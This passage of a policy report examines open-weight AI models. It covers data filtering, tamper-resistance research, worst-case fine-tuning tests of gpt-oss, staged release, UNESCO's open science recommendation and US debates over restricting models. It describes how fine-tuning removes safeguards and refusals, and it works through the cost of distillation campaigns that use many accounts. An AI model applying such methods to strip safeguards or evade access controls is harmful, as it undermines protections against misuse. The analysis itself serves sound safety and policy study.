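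Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models did well. An attacker could get a similar effect by connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the information by searching may not need the model. But experts search for technical information better than novices do. Casper and colleagues, in their paper on open technical problems, say nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models.

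Filtering training data seems to work best on specialised facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. A model needs rare knowledge to explain a laboratory technique but not to be abusive. Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Results on larger and smaller models

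OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion weights. The company filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but no such cut to its biology data. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology.

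This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' result. Their strict filter removed anything that looked suspicious, whereas a model trained on half of a large collection of biology papers can still learn a lot of biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on the missing data, but that is hardly reassuring if it's because the model has already learned the subject.

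Studies from 2026 suggest that filtering has a bigger effect on larger models, but they tested smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine. They removed individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents, so a news story with one sentence about a disease could stay in the data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Dropping whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with 1/30 of the computing power.

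Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, left viral proteins out of the training data for models that analyse protein sequences. The largest model had 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning them on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. Most of those sequences are in public databases, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay experts to produce them.

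It is unclear how these results would apply to the largest open models. Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover the missing ability, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many weights as any model in these three filtering studies.

Another approach is to confine a dangerous ability to one part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

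### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers add many safeguards after the model has learned the dangerous material. In unlearning, for example, they train a finished model to scramble its internal response to dangerous text while leaving its response to other text alone. Some developers also simulate an attacker. They repeatedly fine-tune the model to do harm, see how its weights change, and adjust the weights so that the next attempt works less well.

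These methods usually perform much better in their inventors' tests than in other people's. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps against outside testers. The gap exists partly because the training mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues cite cases in which testers broke leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

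The inventors also tend to test their defences against too few attacks. An outsider can change the size of each training step, use different data, or edit the weights directly, and a defence that works against one of these may fail against another. Defences that last longer often damage the model's general knowledge or make its writing less fluent.

Late safeguards can keep a model from using harmful text supplied in a prompt, which filtering doesn't prevent. In O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, kept models from using the passages they were given. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone against several kinds of attack, but every combination failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

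Because safeguards added at the end of training are so easy to remove, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, started earlier. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, as Rathi and Radford had, but then used some of them as negative examples. Normal training steps adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting text. After every 50 of these steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting the negative examples.

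On their largest model, which had about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from about threefold on their smallest model to twentyfold on the largest, with little damage to general performance. But the model had learned from roughly 20 billion tokens, so the attack needed only about 0.01 per cent as much text:

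2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001

That is about the length of twenty books and far less than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, which probably takes longer to learn than the style of a medical paper.

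Tamper resistance has therefore made safeguards only slightly harder to remove so far. Once one person has removed them, others can download the altered model.

### Testing the worst case

A developer that expects people to remove its safeguards needs to know what the model can do without them. Wallace and colleagues' study, which OpenAI used in deciding to publish gpt-oss, is the most detailed public example of such a test. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

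Researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe questions. It almost stopped refusing, and its general abilities didn't suffer. They then trained one version for biology, teaching it to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The comparisons were with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to simulate an attacker who had got round its safeguards.

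The specialised biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

The hacking version improved very little and never beat o3. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused hacking tasks in these tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

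According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specialised versions did not reach "High" capability. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The study is more informative than a test of whether the released model refuses harmful requests, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and judged the results. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might make gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. But they didn't fine-tune the other open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The result also applies only to the techniques of 2025, and an attacker can combine the same weights with better tools years later.

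Few other developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, and only the gpt-oss report included tests of tampering. Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing training data for safety. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace the model. The developers may have done some of these things without reporting them.

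### What a staged release buys

When OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. A group of its research partners found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. In August, two recent graduates announced that they had built their own version of the largest model with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released its own largest model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

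The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and build tools for detecting the model's writing. It can't have prevented much harm if the full model was fairly harmless, and the graduates' copy limited how long OpenAI could have held the full model back.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, giving more people access to the same model at each stage. According to Tse and colleagues, it cited the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then offered it more widely as an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

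While a model is available only as a service, its developer can watch how people use it, fix faults and still decide not to publish. Security partners can use it to find flaws in important software before attackers can download the model, although this protects only organisations that install the fixes in time. The head start also shrinks if another developer publishes an equally capable model first.

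Releasing a model in stages doesn't make the model itself less dangerous. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches used GLM-5.3, but it isn't publicly known whether they downloaded the weights or used an online service.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical options between offering a model as a service and releasing it fully. In split deployment, users run part of the model on their own computers and the developer runs the rest, so the developer can still cut off their access. This is slow because the two parts have to exchange data for every word the model writes. Users might also be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

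### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues try to turn these measures into a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Z.AI publishes powerful open-weight models, so it knows the practical problems but also has an interest in rules it can meet.

They ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, and who will be able to oversee them.
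- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with a developer's resources. It also includes accidents and flaws in the model.
- **Enabling capability:** the abilities that would make the harm possible, including any that a well-resourced group could add by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand the harm and recover, for example through secure computer networks or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

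A model crosses the threshold when the danger from its environment, threats and capabilities is more than society can absorb. The developer then places it in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra safeguards | Restricts access or releases in stages |
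| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open-weight models because a closed service can block some misuse. Suppose criminals ask a closed model for help 1,000 times, and the service's filters and bans stop all but 50 attempts. If the criminals have the weights, all 1,000 get through, so an open model would have to be 20 times less useful to them to carry the same risk. This calculation assumes that the service's safeguards work, but Tse and colleagues admit that safeguards sometimes fail.

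The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open models because many of the usual precautions depend on controlling access. A developer can restrict access for a time, but before publishing the weights it has to judge whether the remaining safeguards will still work after fine-tuning. Judging by the evidence on tampering, they often won't.

The thresholds are vague. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement and give no formula for weighing the four dimensions, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Societal resilience is especially hard to judge, because people can download a model just as easily in countries that couldn't cope with it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review their thresholds as models improve, to address the cumulative risk of successive releases.

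If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the response falls to the websites that share it, the companies that host it and the people criminals might use it to attack.

### Tracing copies and derivatives

Those websites and companies first need to recognise the model, which someone may have renamed or fine-tuned. A developer can help by adding a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the model or its output. Some watermarks depend on the program that picks each word, so a user can avoid them by switching to another program. Others are built into the weights, as a slight pattern in the numbers or an unusual response to a particular input. These are harder to remove, but fine-tuning, compressing or merging models can weaken them.

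Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to infer whether one was derived from the other, even if neither has a watermark. One comparison takes little compute, but comparing every pair in a collection of 5,000 models would require about 12.5 million comparisons (5,000 × 4,999 ÷ 2), and people may upload thousands of new models a day. Existing methods also work poorly on models derived from several others, and on distillation, in which a new model is trained on an older one's outputs without copying its weights.

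A developer might also use a zero-knowledge proof, which Kroll and colleagues proposed for government offices, to show that it left certain data out of a model's training. For a large model, this would currently take far too much computing power.

If these methods improve, a site like Hugging Face could use them to find and remove modified copies of a dangerous model, and investigators could link an attack to the model used in it. Neither would stop someone from using a copy they already have and keep offline.

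## What does UNESCO's open science recommendation ask of AI?

Nobody can recall a published model, so much of the argument is about whether to publish it. Governments have agreed on little about that, but they have agreed on how open science in general should be. In November 2021, 193 countries adopted a recommendation that UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, calls the first international standard-setting text on open science. The text mentions AI only twice and never mentions model weights, so its implications for AI depend on how people read provisions written for other kinds of code and data.

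### A recommendation, not a treaty

UNESCO's General Conference can adopt conventions, which bind the countries that ratify them, or recommendations, which aren't binding. In the Recommendation on Open Science, UNESCO (2021) asks governments to put its principles into effect through laws or other measures that fit their constitutions. It also asks them to report on what they have done. These reports are due every four years, according to UNESCO's *First consultation on the implementation of the 2021 Recommendation on Open Science* (2024). A government that ignores the Recommendation or sends no report faces no penalty.

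UNESCO addressed the Recommendation to governments, so a university or company has no legal duties under it unless a government writes them into law or makes them a condition of funding.

### What should be open

UNESCO defines open scientific knowledge as publications, research data, educational resources, software and hardware that people can obtain free of charge, reuse, adapt and pass on. A software release must include the source code in a form that people can modify, under a licence that lets them study, change and share it. These terms are close to the four freedoms in the Open Source AI Definition. UNESCO adds that replication generally requires open data and a specification of the computing environment as well as the code.

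Most open-weight models would fail that standard, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code.

It is less clear whether UNESCO expects researchers to publish weights. The closest category is research data, since weights aren't source code. That category covers "both raw and processed" data and isn't limited to the examples in the text. Weights are derived from training data, so they could count as processed data. A developer could reply that its weights are a product, not a record of research, and that the drafters would have listed weights if they had meant to include them. For a research model, the broader reading seems better, because other scientists can't check or build on its results without the weights.

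The Recommendation mentions AI twice, both times as a tool for scientists. It encourages governments to fund open tools that search and analyse linked publications, while addressing the risks of using AI in them. It also lists AI among the skills researchers need. UNESCO (2025) later described the Recommendation's position more strongly, writing in a statement to a UN commission that it "underscores the transformative potential" of combining AI with open science.

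### The test in paragraph 8

Paragraph 8 of the Recommendation sets the rule for exceptions. Access to scientific knowledge should be "as open as possible", and anyone who wants to restrict it has to meet several conditions:

1. **A listed reason.** The only acceptable reasons are human rights, national security, confidentiality, privacy and respect for the people studied, legal process and public order, intellectual property, personal information, sacred and secret indigenous knowledge, and threatened species.
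2. **Proportion.** The restriction must be justified and go no further than the reason requires.
3. **Partial access where possible.** Data or code that can't be public may still go to specific users who meet defined criteria. Anonymisation and supervised access can help researchers share as much as possible.
4. **Review.** The need for a restriction may change, so data may become open later, or stop being open.

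The recommendation's list of exceptions to openness doesn't include misuse, so someone who wants to restrict a model for fear that criminals will use it for cyberattacks has to argue from national security or public order. The paragraph on open hardware allows people to circulate software code and equipment freely if they comply with national law on safe use. A government with such a law for AI would have a second basis for restricting a model. UNESCO's 2025 summary of the exceptions gave privacy, intellectual property and endangered species among its examples but left out national security.

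UNESCO's provision on review allows for restrictions "at a later point" but doesn't address the possibility that they might come too late. It therefore doesn't fit published model weights, which nobody can recall.

### Three models under paragraph 8

The recommendation is clearest about models trained with public money. Governments should ensure that publicly funded research, including its data, software and source code, is openly licensed or in the public domain, subject to the exceptions in paragraph 8. If a research council pays universities to train a language model, as Swiss public institutions did with Apertus, the council has to justify anything it withholds. It can't withhold the training code to give domestic companies a head start, because paragraph 8 doesn't list that as a reason. It can withhold patients' records or copyrighted books, but it should still publish the rest of the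 data and, on the broader reading, the weights.

The recommendation is less clear about whether a licence can restrict use. Researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and published it under terms that forbid certain harmful uses. UNESCO accepts reuse and redistribution "under specific conditions" without naming them, so BLOOM's makers could say that they comply. A critic could answer that the paragraph on open source software gives people the right to use and modify such software, and mentions no forbidden uses.

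UNESCO is more willing than the Open Source Initiative to let communities keep control of their data. It recognises indigenous peoples' right to govern data about their traditional knowledge. The New Zealand broadcaster that leaves its Māori recordings under the control of the communities that gave them could therefore claim to practise open science as UNESCO defines it.

The recommendation requires much less of a company's most advanced model. Open science principles "should also guide" privately funded research, but the provision on open licences covers only publicly funded work. The company can say that its model is a commercial product and not science. It can also rely on intellectual property, which includes trade secrets under World Trade Organization rules.

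Someone who wants more disclosure could argue that secrecy should be proportionate to the reason for it. Protecting a secret training method might justify withholding the training code, but hardly the questions and answers behind a published test score. They could also point out that a company that publishes scientific findings is doing science, and that UNESCO's principles include scrutiny and reproducibility.

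UNESCO's recommendation wouldn't have required Google DeepMind to release AlphaFold 3's code with its paper in *Nature*. It says that the data and software behind a publication should go into an open repository, but only if they are already "openly licensed or dedicated to the public domain", so it doesn't cover code that a developer chooses not to license openly.

The recommendation is more useful for deciding who controls partial access. Under paragraph 8, local, national or regional "governing instances" set the criteria. DeepMind decides for itself which academics may have AlphaFold 3's weights. On a strict reading, a research council or another independent body should set the rules, although a company might argue that its own board qualifies as a governing instance.

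Under the recommendation, governments should also prevent vendor lock-in and keep any company from dominating the market for services relating to science. This matters because so many researchers rely on closed models. A science ministry could cite this provision when negotiating a contract, for example to keep old model versions available so that researchers can repeat their studies. The provision doesn't cover chatbots sold to the general public.

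The hardest case is a biological design model, which proposes new proteins or DNA sequences. It might help a laboratory develop a vaccine, or help someone make a virus more dangerous. National security is an obvious reason to restrict it, so the disagreement is about whether a restriction is proportionate to the risk. UNESCO doesn't say how likely or serious a harm must be to justify a restriction.

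To be proportionate, a restriction should be the narrowest one that works. The Arc Institute, an American non-profit, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for its DNA model Evo 2, and published the weights, code and data. This restricts other scientists much less than keeping the whole model private. But Maiwald and colleagues cheaply restored abilities that protein models lacked because of similar filtering. If that is also possible with a more dangerous model, a government could reasonably conclude that filtering isn't enough and that only approved users should have the weights.

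Approving users can also conflict with UNESCO's principle that access should be open regardless of nationality or income. A committee that mostly approved applicants from rich countries might protect security but violate that principle. To avoid this, it would need to judge applicants by their laboratory's safety and purpose, and help those who can't afford the paperwork. Paragraph 8 seems to support starting with supervised access when there is credible evidence of danger, since the developer can still publish the model if later tests are reassuring.

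### The recommendation on AI ethics

On the same day, the General Conference also adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (UNESCO, 2021), which governments apply "on a voluntary basis". It mainly concerns people affected by AI systems, whereas the open science recommendation mainly concerns those who produce and use research.

| | Open science | Ethics of AI |
|---|---|---|
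| Starting point | Access as open as possible | Transparency appropriate to the context and impact |
| Limits | A fixed list, including national security and intellectual property | A balance with other principles, such as privacy, safety and security |
| Code and data | Open licences for publicly funded work | Sharing may be necessary when a system seriously threatens human rights |
| Testing before release | No specific provision | Broad testing of systems that may threaten human rights |
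| Private companies | Open science principles should guide their research | Governments should encourage them to give scientists access to data |
| Market power | No dominant company in services for science | No abuse of dominance in AI data, research, technology or markets |

The ethics text gives critics of open weights a firmer basis for caution because it includes safety as a reason to limit transparency. It also asks governments to work with researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses of AI.

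UNESCO wants AI systems to be auditable and traceable, and doesn't treat secrecy as the safe choice. It wants governments to have enforceable transparency rules that also cover information of public interest held by companies. It recommends open repositories for publicly funded or publicly held data and source code. It also says that people whose rights are affected by a decision should be able to learn the reasons and ask a member of staff to review it. Those two rights would probably have helped Rotterdam's welfare claimants more than a copy of the fraud model.

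Neither text says which takes priority if they conflict. A government can often follow both, for example by testing a publicly funded model for dangerous abilities and then publishing the weights if the results are acceptable.

### What UNESCO has done since

*Open data for AI* (2023), UNESCO's first detailed guidance on openness for AI, sets out twelve steps for governments, such as writing a policy, choosing datasets and keeping them accurate. One step is to make data "AI ready", which means putting them in a machine-readable format and, for some kinds of training, cleaning and labelling them. Under the guidance, governments should open a dataset if people have asked for it or if similar data have proved useful elsewhere, unless privacy, intellectual property or national security prevents it. They should explain any refusal.

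The guidelines let governments choose a licence that stops people from sharing modified data, although the Recommendation defines open knowledge as something people can adapt and redistribute. The guidelines' section on AI risks is about attackers who tamper with public datasets, for instance by swapping labels so that a model learns incorrect ones. It doesn't discuss people who misuse a released model.

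In June 2024 UNESCO and the Royal Society held an event on AI and open science. UNESCO's *Making AI more open could accelerate research and tech transfer* (2024) reports that private companies' dominance of AI discourages scientists from publishing their algorithms and training data. The British ambassador to UNESCO, Anna Nsubuga, said that "we must insist that AI-based research meet open science principles".

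The Royal Society had recommended much the same nine days earlier, but also called for more work on the safety and security risks of releasing models and data. It thinks UNESCO's flexible approach fits well with "gradual" openness, in which developers release a model together with detailed guidance and safeguards. UNESCO's text allows this interpretation because it states that there is no single way to practise open science.

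The two organisations planned a practical factsheet. By November 2025, when AI models had improved a great deal, UNESCO reported that a working group was drafting material on how AI and open science can reinforce each other.

Countries' first progress reports were due in 2025. UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025) counts 77 reports by that June, from about 40 per cent of the 194 member states. Some governments reported better coordination and new national platforms, while others described low awareness, fragmented systems and trouble changing how they assess research.

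Assessment matters because preparing data and code for others takes time that researchers could spend writing another paper. Persic (2025), in *Keynote speech by Dr Ana Persic at CERRA 2025*, reported that 51 countries had initiatives to review their assessment systems so that they fit open science. The figure comes from governments' own reports, which are better evidence of new policies than of changes in what researchers share.

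UNESCO has also helped to develop common principles for measuring progress. The Open Science Monitoring Initiative's *The Principles of Open Science Monitoring* describes them as "aspirational" and not prescriptive. LaLIST's *Le Conseil exécutif de l’UNESCO prend note des principes du suivi scientifique* (2026), a French notice from November 2026, reports that UNESCO's Executive Board had taken note of them. In UN language, this is weaker than approving them. UKSG's *UNESCO launches new open science platform* (2026) reports that UNESCO released the platform as free and open-source software, which follows its own advice on software.

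Governments have taken up the ethics recommendation too. Over 70 countries are using a UNESCO method to assess their readiness for AI, including their data-sharing rules. According to UNESCO, Chile drew up a technical standard for open data and relaunched its national data portal after its assessment. This is some evidence that a voluntary text can influence policy, although Chile might have made the changes anyway.

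### Weak force and a departing member

A government that already wants openness can use the Recommendation to justify a funding rule or a purchasing contract, but the text provides no way to compel a government that doesn't. More than half of the member states had sent no report by June 2025, and even full reporting wouldn't oblige any company to publish anything. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, told the forum in September 2026 that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI.

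The exceptions weaken the recommendation further. A company can cite intellectual property for almost any closed model, and a government can cite national security without publishing its evidence. The only real check on either claim is that restrictions must be proportionate, and UNESCO has no court or inspectors to enforce this. A stricter test would probably have won support from fewer countries. Some exceptions, such as those for patients' records, are necessary for openness to be acceptable at all.

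The United States has a particularly loose connection to both recommendations. It left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it had no vote in 2021, and it rejoined in 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. It will then no longer take part in the reporting, although many of the companies with the most advanced closed models are American.

The US departure changes little in law, because UNESCO's recommendations don't bind even its members. It may affect UNESCO's budget more, since the United States has been paying about 8 per cent of it. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) records that in October 2025 the board was already discussing budget constraints and the effect of withdrawals. A smaller budget would make it harder for UNESCO to help poorer countries with the data and computing that open science requires.

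### Taking without giving back

Openness may also benefit companies that share little in return. If a university publishes its data and code, as UNESCO recommends, a company can use them to train a model that it keeps private. The Recommendation contributes to this imbalance because it asks for open licences on publicly funded work but asks only that its principles guide private research.

UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science warns against unfair extraction of data and knowledge, and lists the privatisation of research data among the possible side effects of openness. It asks governments to discuss the exploitation of data "by more advanced technologies" and to regulate partnerships with companies. It doesn't specify what a company that trains AI on public data owes in return.

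AlphaFold shows how uncertain the return on sharing data can be. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling for about fifty years. The company gave a lot back, including a free database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures, which it published with a European research institute. But DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs shared much less of their later systems, and the scientists who had contributed data had no say in how much they got back.

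Share-alike licences, which require anyone who publishes an adapted work to license it on the same terms, are unlikely to solve this. UNESCO allows them, but it is legally unsettled whether a model's weights count as an adaptation of its training data. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may also not have published an adaptation. Closing public data to companies would hurt start-ups and clinics more than the largest developers, who can buy data or collect it from their own users.

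Governments have more influence over a company when it wants something from them. They could offer public computing power or health data on condition that the company publishes the resulting model or lets independent scientists examine it. Such a condition would be supported by UNESCO's call for regulation to prevent unfair profit from publicly funded science.

Companies that promote openness may have their own reasons for working with UNESCO. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics, a UNESCO research institute, is a founding member of an alliance for open AI led by IBM and Meta, and has launched a prize with IBM for open approaches to AI. These ties don't make the work less useful, but they are a reason for UNESCO to seek advice from people who have no commercial interest in it.

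Countries also differ in how much they can gain from what others publish. UNESCO reports that 17 per cent of people in rural Kenya have an internet connection, compared with 44 per cent in the country's cities. Its *Open Science Outlook 1* (2023) found that access to open science and its benefits was still unequal between regions and disciplines. Publishing more models won't close that gap unless governments also pay for connections, computers and training.

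The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, which issued a Preliminary Report in 2026. That July, UN experts warned that time to control AI was running out and that the technology could widen inequality, according to Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026). UNN's *ООН попереджає, що ШІ може посилити глобальну нерівність*, a Ukrainian news report, says uneven access to AI could deepen inequality. These two concerns conflict for open weights, because publishing a model lets people in poorer countries run it without a foreign company's permission but also leaves governments unable to withdraw it later.

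## Should governments restrict open models?

A government can't take back a published model, but it can influence which models developers publish and what law-abiding people do with the copies. Its options range from funding open models to banning them. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Option | What the government does | What it could achieve once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
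| Support | Pays for computing power, data or domestic open models | Gives users an alternative to a model it distrusts |
| Disclosure | Makes companies state which models they use | Reveals declared uses, but not private or disguised copies |
| Procurement limits | Keeps a model out of government systems and contracts | Clears those systems and leaves everyone else free to use the model |
| Testing before release | Examines a model's dangerous abilities, or makes its developer do so | Comes too late to stop that model, but the results can help defenders prepare |
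| Licensing | Forbids developers to release certain models without permission | Can punish an unlicensed release and stop the next one |
| Export control | Requires permission to send chips, weights or access abroad | Can limit the chips available for future models, but can't retrieve weights |
| Ban | Forbids people to use, host or share a model | Makes companies and websites drop it, but hardly affects criminals with private copies |

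Every option also has a geographical limit. The US government can order a Californian company to submit a model for testing, but not a company in Beijing. It can influence that company only if the company wants something the US controls, such as chips or access to American customers.

### From monitoring to promotion

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence about the risks, judge it against set thresholds, and be ready to limit access to models that crossed them.

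This approach keeps useful models available while evidence is limited. But to act in time, officials have to learn about dangerous abilities before a model is released, which is difficult if the developer is abroad.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, and called for easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities. One reason was to increase American influence, since open models that businesses and researchers adopt could become global standards.

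The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans asked Trump to back low-cost American models. Good American alternatives would make companies less dependent on China, but they wouldn't reduce misuse, because criminals can download American models too.

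### Kimi K3 and the July letter

In July 2026 the discussion in Washington turned to restrictions. *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported on 8 July that the government was unhappy about American companies using Chinese models to cut costs. The same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

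Nvidia organised the industry's response, an open letter on American AI leadership. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft were among those who signed it on 24 July. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later, after people had noticed their absence, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because, on 22 July, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position that put them at odds with supporters of open models.

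The signatories said open weights protect against lock-in and create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model makers. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey, who runs an association of nearly 200 start-ups, as calling a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company that didn't sign. In a position published on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

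Amodei asked for three other measures. He wanted the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, to act against large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

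### Does mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, was not persuaded. His headline accuses Anthropic of wanting to "ban everything that makes them good".

Mandatory testing could block the release of any open model above a certain level of ability, however careful its developer was. Suppose the law forbids developers to release any model that would give criminals serious help with cyberattacks, and two companies have equally capable models, one closed and one open. The closed model passes because its owner's filters and monitoring stop most attempts at misuse, but the open one fails because testers have to assume that users will remove its safeguards.

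The objection holds for a strict pass-or-fail rule for the most capable models. It is much weaker against a rule that only requires developers to run tests and publish the results, since they could still release the model. The level of the threshold matters too. In OpenAI's own worst-case tests, gpt-oss fell short of the company's "High" level even after hostile fine-tuning, so a threshold set there would not have stopped its release. But as open models improve, more of them would reach a fixed threshold each year.

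Amodei says tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous, and nobody should assume the result. He also points to research on modular training, which might let developers remove a dangerous ability before they publish the weights. If that works on large models, an open model could pass a strict test. Otherwise, mandatory testing with a strict threshold would effectively ban the strongest open models, even if its supporters don't intend that.

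An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position between the two. It calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that the industry campaign went too far, because developers still have a duty to reduce the foreseeable risks of ordinary use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also supports regulating models by their abilities and risks rather than by openness alone. It finds Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

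### The August testing framework

The White House had already moved towards testing. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August officials discussed the details with AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) of The Wall Street Journal reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. Developers are to submit the covered models voluntarily, although executives said refusing would be risky.

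The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The report adds that open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their abilities jump.

There is a practical case for the exemption. If the strongest closed models are some months ahead, testing those gives the government the earliest warning. The exemption also spares American open developers delays that their Chinese competitors don't face. But it leaves out the models in which a danger that testers miss is harder to fix. A rule that covered any model above a given level of ability would make more sense, and would still exempt most open models.

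### The distillation dispute

Much of the pressure to restrict Chinese models comes from the accusation that their developers copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful for this.

Distillation can cost very little compared with training a frontier model from scratch. Suppose a developer wants 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, and the service charges $15 per million tokens:

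10 million × 2,000 = 20 billion tokens

20,000 million-token units × $15 = $300,000

A single account limited to 1,000 requests a day would need more than 27 years to collect them, but 200 accounts could do it in 50 days. This is why the accusations so prominently feature fake accounts and proxies, which hide where requests come from.

In April 2026 the White House accused China of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known campaign of this kind against it. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run such campaigns, probably with their government's awareness.

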